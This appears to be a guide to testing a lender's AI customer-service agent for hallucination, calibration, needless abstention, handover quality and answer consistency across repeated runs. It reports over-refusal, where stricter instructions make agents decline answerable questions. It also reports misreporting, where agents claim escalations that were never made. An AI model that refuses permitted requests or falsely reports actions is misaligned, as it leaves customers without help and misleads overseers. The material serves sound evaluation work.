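Claude 5 Sonnet came first because it was better calibrated, even though it gave unhedged wrong answers to 16% of the questions, compared with 11% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The lender's customers never see a confidence score, so the lender might reasonably prefer Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers say that their weights reflect a judgment about how much each kind of failure matters, and that other settings may need different weights.

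The models had no search tools and could not reason before answering, so the scores are weak evidence of how a complete agent would behave. Compared with the human coders' labels, the automatic labels also exaggerated the differences between models.

*Refusing the Impossible* is more useful for seeing how models hedge in practice. Across 17 open models, 54% of the responses to impossible requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. Two thirds of the hallucinations carried no warning. When asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented package, the largest model described how to install it, listed its options and added a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models responded to this request as if the package existed.

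Stronger models hedged more often, which the researchers take as a sign that the models noticed the problem before going ahead. From the smallest to the largest models, the hallucination rate fell from 84% to 32% on logically impossible tasks, but only from 88% to 61% on requests about plausible things that do not exist. An invented loan product resembles the second group, because nothing in its name shows that it is not real.

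A hedge is more useful if the customer can act on it. "I'm not certain, so please check the fee schedule before you pay" gives the customer a next step, while "probably" in front of a figure is easy to miss. For each hedge, the lender can record whether the agent said what was uncertain and how to find out.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests rank models by *accuracy*, the share of questions they answer correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarizes a paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that this encourages models to make things up. A model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point if it guesses September 10, but is certain to score nothing if it says it does not know. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses gets the higher score, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models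 that guess.

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it cannot infer an arbitrary fact, such as someone's birthday, that rarely or never appeared there. Later training could teach the model to abstain when it lacks the answer, but developers have little reason to train for this when models are scored on accuracy.

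Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering. Call this threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)k

Answering should be worth exactly as much as abstaining when p equals t. Setting t − (1 − t)k to zero gives

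k = t / (1 − t)

A model then gets the highest expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Applying the penalty to 100 questions gives:

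| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 75% | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 90% | 9 | −212 | −651 |

The older model has higher accuracy, but it attempted 51 more questions and got only 2 more right, so it scores lower at any threshold above 2/51, or about 4%. At a threshold of 50%, a model that always abstained would score zero, which is higher than either model's score. But the prompts didn't mention the penalty, and both models might have abstained more often if the prompts had stated a threshold.

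The lender can choose the threshold by comparing costs, so it need not be arbitrary. If a correct answer saves a £5 phone call and a wrong fee costs £45 in refunds and complaints, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 90%. A question about branch opening times might need only 50%. Accuracy scoring also has a threshold, but it is fixed at zero.

The scheme also assumes that a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. OpenAI replies that it can be easier for a model to recognize that it can't answer a question than to answer it. Its example is a model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline a question in Māori, but that is an easy case. The calibration scores that Şenol and colleagues reported ranged from 0.26 to 0.86, and a model near the bottom of that range could not apply a 90% threshold reliably. A model may also state an answer confidently when it is unsure, as Claude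 Opus 5 sometimes did, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

It is harder to establish how much of today's hallucination comes from the way developers score their models. OpenAI's argument about incentives is plausible, but the two models it compares differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess. Training the same model twice, changing only the scoring, would be a better test. The lender can use the penalty without settling this, because it needs to tell wrong answers from abstentions whatever their cause.

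### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

OpenAI wants the main rankings to change, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. One widely used ranking has moved in this direction. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. According to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), the original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and models answered them without search or other tools. Right answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged.

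Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The formula excludes correct answers. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

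This rate can get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the 40 it skipped, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%. Partly for this reason, a model can lead on knowledge and do poorly on this measure. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and the best overall AA-Omniscience score, but Artificial Analysis ranked it 15th on how often it avoided a wrong answer when it could not get the question right.

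Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but it usually guesses when it does not know. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% is the lowest rate of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly.

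The share of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers that are wrong should be smaller than the "4.2% of the time" that Voss says it hallucinates. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives the model's overall score as 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 56% correctly and just under 2% wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest.

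xAI's Grok 4.20 held the record in March 2026, with a rate of 22%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. The improvement from 22% to 4.2% is only approximate because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October, removing those that had become too easy or were public, adding new ones and correcting others.

The same update made AA-Omniscience 15% of the company's main ranking, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. These weights discourage some guesses. If a model answers 50% of questions correctly and 10% incorrectly, answering one more question instead of abstaining raises its combined score only if the answer has a better than 56% chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, any chance above zero would be enough. The 56% threshold is still below the 90% that the lender wants for fees.

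AA-Omniscience tests models on facts recalled from memory, but the lender's agent has to detect when a document is missing. The lender should therefore use these rates only to choose which models to try.

### The cost of excess caution

A developer can lower almost any hallucination rate by making the agent decline to answer more often. Hintsanen told GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. On 50 questions, its hallucination rate fell from 30% to zero, but it also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. With only ten answerable questions, the true rate of needless abstention could be from about 2% to 40%.

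Hintsanen also tried a program that blocked replies with weak support. It blocked no replies to answerable questions, but it let through wrong answers to 7 of the 10 questions with conflicting sources. GPT-4o had consistently given the answer from one of the two sources, so the program found nothing unusual. These models are old, but the conflict would be just as hard for a similar program to detect today.

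Some models are rarely too cautious. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models refused only 1 of 1,547 requests that they could have fulfilled, so a developer could have made them much more cautious before unnecessary refusals became a nuisance.

For the lender, the answer depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Half of the questions in its test were unanswerable, but suppose that only 5% are in real use. If customers ask 20,000 questions a month and the agent behaves as it did in the test, it will produce:

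| | 1,000 unanswerable questions | 19,000 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions and real escalations | 650 | 2,660 |
| Wrong answers, fabrications and false escalations | 170 | 760 |
| Hedged guesses | 180 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 0 | 15,580 |

In the test, 65 of the 79 abstentions and real escalations (82%) were justified, but in real use only 650 of 3,310 (20%) would be. Most customers the agent turned away would have asked a question it could have answered. They might phone the lender, give up, or keep rewording the question until the agent guessed.

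Suppose the lender now tries stricter instructions. On answerable questions, correct answers fall from 82% to 68% and wrong ones from 4% to 2%. On unanswerable questions, fabrications fall from 17% to 7%, and hedged guesses stay the same. The agent would then give 480 fewer false replies each month, but also 2,660 fewer correct answers.

The lender can use Kalai and colleagues' penalty to decide whether that exchange is worthwhile. The stricter version loses about 5.5 correct answers for each false one it avoids, so it is better only if a false answer does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That corresponds to a threshold of about 85%. Stricter instructions would make sense for fees, where the threshold is 90%, but not for opening times.

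A model update can also reduce abstention. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which differs between a trivia game and a lending decision.

Before adding instructions, the lender should find out why the agent declined each answerable question. If the search step failed to find the fee schedule, telling the agent to answer more often would turn a needless abstention into a fabrication, while better search would reduce both.

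### What makes a handover useful

When the agent cannot answer, it should say why. Shanivendra (2026), in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, makes this point about software for tax officials, where a confident misreading of the rules can do more harm than an admission of uncertainty. An official who knows that the system found no guidance for a particular state can look for it, but one who sees only "I can't help with that" doesn't know what to look for.

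A handover has the further job of letting a member of staff take over without starting again. If the lender's agent opens a case that says only "Customer has a question about their loan", the loans team has to contact the customer and ask what the question was. A more useful note would read:

"The customer wants to know the cost of paying off their loan on Friday. The balance is £8,000 and the loan is 14 months old. I could not find a current fee schedule for personal loans. I have not given the customer a figure."

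In the note, the agent tells the team what the customer wants and by when, what it has confirmed, what is missing, and what it has told the customer. The last item matters if the agent has guessed a fee, because someone has to correct the guess. The agent could also get any statement in the note wrong, so the auditor should check each one against the log.

The lender follows up the 40 escalations that its agent claimed in the test:

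| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| No case existed | 5 |
| The case went to the wrong team | 4 |
| The right team had to ask the customer for details again | 10 |
| The right team could start work immediately | 21 |

Only 21 of the 40 handovers (53%) worked as intended. The lender should count the missing handovers, which are fabrications, separately from the misdirected and incomplete ones, which are faults in the service.

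The auditor should also check what the agent promised the customer. If the agent wrote "someone will call you today" and the loans team usually takes three days, the promise is unsupported even though the case exists. The lender can give the agent the team's response times and a phone number for customers who cannot wait.

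## Testing whether the agent gives the same answer twice

The lender has to ask its agent each question many times to measure repeated-query consistency, because a single reply cannot show how much the answers vary.

### Five ways to ask again

Suppose the late-payment fee on the lender's US loans is $25, and last year it was $35 (the lender's cases and figures in this section are all invented). The lender can ask its agent about the fee again in five ways:

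| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Identical question | Only the session | Wording, account, documents, instructions and model |
| Reworded question | The wording, but not the meaning | Everything else, including the correct answer |
| Challenge | The customer disputes the answer in the same conversation | The facts and the wording of the challenge |
| Another day | The date | Wording, account and everything else the lender controls |
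| Model update | The model | Wording, account, documents and instructions |

Except in the challenge test, each run should start in a new session with no memory of earlier runs, so that the agent cannot copy its previous answer. The lender should use a frozen copy of its documents and a test account with a fixed balance. It should also log the model version and the search results so that it can trace any difference between answers to its cause.

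For the rewording test, a person should confirm that every version has the same correct answer. "What is the late fee?" and "How much extra do I owe because I paid late?" may have different answers because the second could include interest. Unclear requests can make an agent look erratic when it is only choosing between reasonable interpretations. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote computer tasks to state exactly what counted as success. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%.

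The customer's manner can also affect the result. In *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a customer-support agent passed the same task 50% or 100% of the time, depending on the simulated customer's personality. The experiment had only 19 simulations, too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the result is a reason to include impatient and vague customers in the test.

The challenge test needs two versions. In one, the agent has correctly said $25 and the customer insists that the fee is $35. In the other, the agent has wrongly said $35 and the customer points to the current fee schedule. An agent that never changes its answer would pass the first version but fail the second.

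Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, asked three models 15 probing questions in a row on each of 1,180 controversial topics. Another model labelled each answer as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear. The label changed about twice per conversation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and nine times for GPT-4o mini, out of 14 possible changes. These models are old, and some of the changes may have been sensible replies to new questions. Changes are easier to interpret when the tester challenges an answer to a question with a known answer, such as the amount of a fee.

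### Why answers vary when nothing has changed

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks a token. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer.

Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model give the same answer twice. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on that token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that repeated runs of a coding agent often diverged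 within the first few percent of their tokens. Many reasoning models also don't let users set the temperature.

Consistency varies between models. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) describes 480 runs of financial tasks, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature. At temperature 0, two small models gave identical output every time, but a model with 120 billion parameters was only 12.5% consistent.

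Removing this randomness does not necessarily make an agent reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller models at temperature 0, with software that kept other requests from affecting the calculation. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose for two models and fell for the third, from 22% to 17%. The lender should therefore test its agent at the settings customers get, even if another setting would give more repeatable results.

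Search can also make answers vary. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT each of 80 questions 20 times. With the GPT-5.5 Instant setting, 44.5% of the web pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. ChatGPT writes its own search queries, which can differ from run to run. The lender's agent searches a much smaller set of documents, but it could still find the current fee schedule in one run and last year's in the next.

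### Comparing the substance of the answers

"The late fee is $25" and "You would pay $25 if your payment arrived late" are the same answer. "The late fee is $35" is a different one, although it differs from the first sentence by a single character. The lender should therefore extract the facts from each reply before comparing:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $25 | $25 | None given |
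| Reason | Payment over 10 days late | Payment over 10 days late | None given |
| Source | Current fee schedule | No source | No source |
| Decision | Answered | Answered | Escalated |

Evaluators can then calculate agreement separately for each row. An agent that always states the right fee but cites a different document each time has a citation problem, which a single score for the whole reply could hide.

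Text-similarity scores are a poor substitute for checking whether the answers agree, because two sentences that state different fees can still be very similar as text. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) uses such scores to compare eight runs of one prompt. It reports an average similarity of 0.664, with 0.921 for factual questions such as a publication's reference.

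The lender can extract fees from replies with a simple program, but grading reasons usually requires a model, which may itself be inconsistent. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of a hallucination checker. In a single run, each version caught only 36–41% of the 59 hallucinations that an audit later confirmed. Combining three runs raised this to 71–80%, though it also collects more false alarms. To separate the grader's inconsistency from the agent's, the lender should have the grader assess some replies more than once.

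### One question asked ten times

The lender asks about the late fee in ten new sessions. The agent gives the correct $25 in seven and $35 in three. Four measures describe this result:

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of all pairs of runs that give the same answer. Ten runs form 45 pairs. Both runs give $25 in 21 pairs and $35 in 3 pairs, so agreement is 24/45, or 53%.

*Entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread. If pᵢ is the share of runs that give answer i, then

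entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when every run gives the same answer. With two possible answers, it cannot exceed 0.69.

*Outcome consistency*, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, depends only on the share p of runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent's score on a task is 1 if it is always right or always wrong, and 0 if it is right half the time. If it is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the score is 0.16. Rabanser and colleagues average the score over all the tasks in a test.

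*Pass^k* ("pass to the power k") estimates the chance that k runs in a row would all be right. With c correct runs out of n,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For three runs, this is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing 0.7 gives 34%, but that shortcut overestimates the true chance on average when there are few runs.

These measures can differ greatly for the same question:

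| Answers in ten runs ($25 is correct) | Pairwise agreement | Entropy | Outcome consistency | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 seven times, $35 three times | 53% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 29% |
| $25 seven times, three different wrong fees | 47% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 29% |
| $25 three times, $35 seven times | 53% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 1% |
| $35 ten times | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Unlike pairwise agreement, pass^3 distinguishes an agent that is usually right from one that is usually wrong. The lender should report both, because pairwise agreement also works for questions with no established correct answer.

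### Separating a real change from ordinary variation

If the lender asks the same question on two different days and gets different answers, the date may not be the cause. In the example above, the agent would give different fees 47% of the time even if the lender asked the two questions minutes apart.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, allow for this when they compare AI search engines. They take the average agreement within each engine and subtract the agreement between the two engines. The lender can do the same with two wordings, two dates or two models:

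penalty = (agreement within A + agreement within B) / 2 − agreement between A and B

Suppose the agent answers a reworded version of the question with $25 twice and $35 eight times. Agreement within this version is 64%. Pairing each of its runs with each run of the original question gives 100 pairs, of which 38 match. The penalty is (53% + 64%) / 2 − 38%, or about 21 percentage points. If the rewording made no difference, the penalty would be close to zero.

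The correction matters when comparing tests from different days. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports that two runs of the same search engine query within a day had an average source overlap of 0.32 to 0.43, where 1 means identical sources. Runs on different days overlapped by similar amounts, so most of the apparent daily change was ordinary variation between runs.

Real changes do build up over longer periods. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examines which pages of a website AI search engines cite more than others. Within two weeks, 63–67% of this pattern was repeatable. Ten weeks later, ChatGPT retained 14% of it, Gemini 29% and Perplexity none. An agent that answers only from the lender's own documents should drift less.

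When the model is updated, the lender can compare the old and new models question by question, as it did with the website and the API, but count the questions that the agent answers correctly every time. Suppose that, out of 120 questions, 20 become consistently correct with the new model and 6 stop being so. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use this method, called *McNemar's test*. The lender should also read the six questions that are no longer consistently correct.

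Testing the new model only on questions that the agent once got wrong would make it look better than it is, as would testing it only on conversations that customers flagged. A question that the agent once answered incorrectly with $35 has a 70% chance of getting the correct answer, $25, next time, even if nobody has fixed anything.

### How many repeats are enough

If a fabrication appears in 10% of runs, the chance of missing it in five runs is 0.9⁵, or 59%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three for conversations, the lender needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this fabrication at least once, and 299 runs for an error that appears in 1% of runs.

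Finding the agent's most common answer may take fewer runs, but only if that answer is much more common than any other. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues studied which item an engine most often put first in a list. Eight runs almost always identified it when it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

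Few lenders could run every question 29 times. A sensible compromise is to ask a broad set of questions five times each, then do many more runs of those that could lead to critical errors. Five runs can show how much answers vary across the whole set, but five correct answers to one question are weak evidence that the sixth will be correct.

Small numbers of runs also distort outcome consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly should score 0. With five runs per question, it would score 0.2 on average, because it would get some questions mostly right or mostly wrong by chance. The lender should therefore compare these scores only between tests with the same number of runs.

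### Why 120 questions asked five times are not 600 observations

Suppose the lender asks 120 questions five times each and finds fabrications in 30 of the 600 answers, or 5%. If it treats the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 7.0%. This interval is too narrow, because the five answers to a question tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a single outdated document could account for five of the 30 fabrications.

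If an agent always repeated itself exactly, the 600 answers would contain no more information than 120. In general, with m answers to each question, the equivalent number of independent answers is

total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between questions, rather than between runs of the same question. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured a ρ of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of professional tasks. If the lender's agent had the same value, its 600 answers would be worth about 146 independent ones, and the interval would run from 2.5% to 9.8%.

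Asking each of the 120 questions 100 times would raise the equivalent number of independent questions only from 146 to 153. To estimate the overall fabrication rate, the lender should therefore spend its budget on new questions. It should repeat questions only to measure consistency.

The lender can also calculate the interval without estimating ρ. A program draws 120 questions at random from the original 120, allowing the same question more than once, and keeps all five answers to each. It calculates the fabrication rate, repeats this a few thousand times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues calculate their intervals in much the same way, by redrawing whole questions.

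### How consistently agents complete tasks

Most research on repeated runs measures whether an agent completes a task, which is related to but different from whether it gives the same facts. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the models on τ-bench, the source of the 26 airline tasks mentioned earlier, and on GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing and work with files. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and also received five reworded versions of the instructions.

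Outcome consistency was low for every model. The newest models solved more tasks than older ones, but their consistency did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the results are weak evidence of how consistent today's best agents are.

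The models handled tool failures well but differed widely in how well they handled rewording. Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. This ratio can miss a lot of inconsistency. For example, it would stay at 1 if rewording made ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the format of multiple-choice medical questions, for example by shuffling the options. The models' overall accuracy barely changed, but the answers to more than half of the questions changed with the format. These were older open models, but the result is still a reason for the lender to compare answers question by question.

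Repeated runs can also change a test's overall score. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded 60,000 attempts at 500 programming tasks, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination. The gap between the best and worst run of the same agent ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new version that scores two or three points higher in a single run may therefore be no better. Two of the agents performed as follows:

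| Model and harness | Solved in an average run | Solved at least once in five runs | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would solve only 0.5% of tasks five times in a row. It actually solved 15.5% five times in a row, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The same clustering is why 600 answers provide much less information than 600 independent answers would.

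Sediqin and colleagues tested more recent models. They had five agents attempt 50 professional tasks five times each, and classed every attempt as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The result varied between attempts on 18% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent agent, and on 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least consistent. On a second benchmark, where the agents tested included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, results varied on 27–42% of tasks.

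The measured consistency also varied between rounds. In a separate round of 87 tasks, including the same 50, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed class on only 25%. At that rate, a random 50 of the 87 would have included about 13 such tasks, but the other round found 23 (46%). A lender that ran a five-repeat test once could easily have published either rate.

### Repeated questions about facts and sources

A few studies from 2026 come closer to the lender's case. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 270 questions from real users about digital security, ten times each. Model graders scored each answer out of 10 and extracted the sentences that addressed the question. Another program then judged whether the sentences from two runs supported or contradicted each other.

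| Model | Questions with an average score of at least 7 | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47% | 97.4% |

Llama 4 Scout gave the worst answers but was the most consistent. Good models gave contradictory answers. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 9 on each of two conflicting answers about HTTPS, the secure version of the web's main protocol. In one run, it answered that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and that the site's domain is genuine. In another, it answered that HTTPS guarantees only encryption.

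The consistency rates are probably too high, because Kim and colleagues counted a question as consistent if the average score across all pairs of runs was above 0.5. If matching fees scored 1 and conflicting fees scored 0, the late-fee example would average 0.53 and count as consistent, even though the agent gave the wrong fee three times in ten.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They asked each engine 200 questions that call for a list, sending each question 50 times from each of two countries, for 60,000 responses in total. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. The 32% is not an error rate, because many of the questions had several good answers.

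Consistency depended far more on the question than on the topic, country or engine. Questions written by the researchers produced more stable answers than questions from existing collections, including real conversations. The lender may therefore overestimate its agent's consistency if its staff write all the test questions.

An agent's cited sources can vary more than one might expect from its answers. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), the overlap in cited websites between two runs of the same query was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) compares a research assistant's reports on the same questions at two dates. Between 34% and 96% of the original references reappeared, depending on the question. Different sources can support the same claim, so the lender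 should check whether the new citation is valid before counting the change as a fault.

### Disagreement as a sign of hallucination

If an agent invents a fee, it may invent a different one the next time it is asked. Researchers have used this idea to detect hallucinations without looking anything up. Two of the best-known methods are *SelfCheckGPT* and *semantic entropy*, both from 2023.

SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same question several more times and checks whether the new answers support or contradict the original. Semantic entropy also starts with several answers, but it groups those that mean the same thing, however they are worded, and calculates the entropy of the groups. In the late-fee example, the groups would be $25 and $35, and the simple count-based entropy would be the 0.61 calculated earlier. With either method, the lender has to choose a score above which it treats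 an answer as suspect.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using five extra answers per question for the methods that need them. These are the AUROC scores on question answering, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
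| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |

*Perplexity* measures how improbable the words in an answer were, according to the probabilities the model assigned them. It did better than both repeated-answer methods for all four models and needs only one answer. However, it requires the token probabilities, which a lender renting a model may not be able to get. The scores may not carry over to a leading commercial model, because all four models are small and the hallucination labels came from GPT-4o mini. None of these methods is accurate enough to replace checking answers against the documents.

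Repeating a question may work better for detecting invented sources. *GhostCite* (2026) measures how often models return to the same citations when asked repeatedly, on a scale from 0 (no repeats) to almost 1. Real citations averaged up to 0.58, and fabricated ones no more than 0.23. A citation that appears in only one of ten runs deserves an early check, although it may be a real but obscure paper.

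The main weakness of all repeated-answer methods is that an agent can give the same false answer every time. If the lender's search step always returns last year's schedule, the agent will answer $35 in all ten runs. Agreement will be perfect and entropy zero, so neither method will flag the error. Ganesh and colleagues found the same problem with falsehoods that a model learned in training. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, for a pregnant patient. The existing detection methods that the researchers examined mostly detected inconsistency rather than error.

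Consistency checks can also miss fabrications that follow from an earlier one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another than for the first in a series. The follow-on fabrications were also nearly four times as common. For example, once an agent has invented section 7.4, it may describe the section's contents in much the same way each time.

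Asking a second model only partly solves the problem, since related models often fail on the same questions. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual questions, the hallucinations of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet overlapped by 61.6%, and those of two DeepSeek models by 65.8%. A different model would also repeat the $35 fee if it read the same outdated schedule.

The lender can still use disagreement between runs to decide which answers people should check first. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the questions on which every run agreed, because a fee the agent misstates every time will mislead more customers than one it misstates three times in ten.

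## Setting limits and testing again after release

After measuring its agent, the lender has to decide whether customers should use it. It should write down its limits before it sees any results, because a team that has just measured a fabrication rate of 4.3% will easily find reasons for a limit of 5%. (All of the lender's figures, limits and cases in this section are invented.)

### Choosing the limits

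The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends setting thresholds before testing. A company can tighten or relax a threshold afterwards if it documents the evidence for the change. For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends *hard gates*, which are limits that good results elsewhere cannot offset. Like Rabanser and colleagues, IMDA warns that a high average can hide dangerous failures, so the lender sets separate limits instead of one limit on a weighted harm score.

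Where no absolute limit is obvious, IMDA suggests comparing the app with similar products, people who do the same work, the underlying model or the app's previous version. The previous version is usually the easiest to test, but small declines can add up. If each release is half a percentage point worse, too little for most tests to detect, the agent will be five points worse after ten releases. The lender should therefore keep at least some limits fixed across releases.

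The lender also has to decide in advance what happens when a confidence interval includes the limit. For errors that harm customers, it requires the whole interval to be below the limit. For needless abstentions and escalations, which mostly lead to a phone call, it requires only the observed rate to be below the limit.

### The lender's completed result

This result is for version A, which made one critical error in 600 conversations. All 18 of its errors are counted as fabrications.

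| Measure | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical errors in random conversations | None in 3,000 | 1 in the first 600 | 0.03% to 0.94% | Fail |
| Fabrications in random conversations | Below 4% | 18 of 600 (3.0%) | 1.9% to 4.7% | Not shown |
| Fabrications in conversations about refused loans | Below 4% | 24 of 300 (8%) | 5% to 12% | Fail |
| Fabrications on unanswerable questions | Below 10% | 17 of 100 (17%) | 11% to 26% | Fail |
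| Needless abstentions and escalations on answerable questions | Below 20% | 14 of 100 (14%) | 9% to 22% | Pass |
| Correct late fee when asked repeatedly | At least 90% of sessions | 7 of 10 (70%) | 40% to 89% | Fail |

Two results have no limit but should be reported on the same page as those that do. The agent's citations supported their claims 80% of the time, and staff could start work immediately on 21 of the 40 handovers it claimed to have made.

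Version A is not ready for release. The critical error alone would be enough to rule it out, and the lender can stop counting after 600 conversations because no later result could bring the agent back within the limit.

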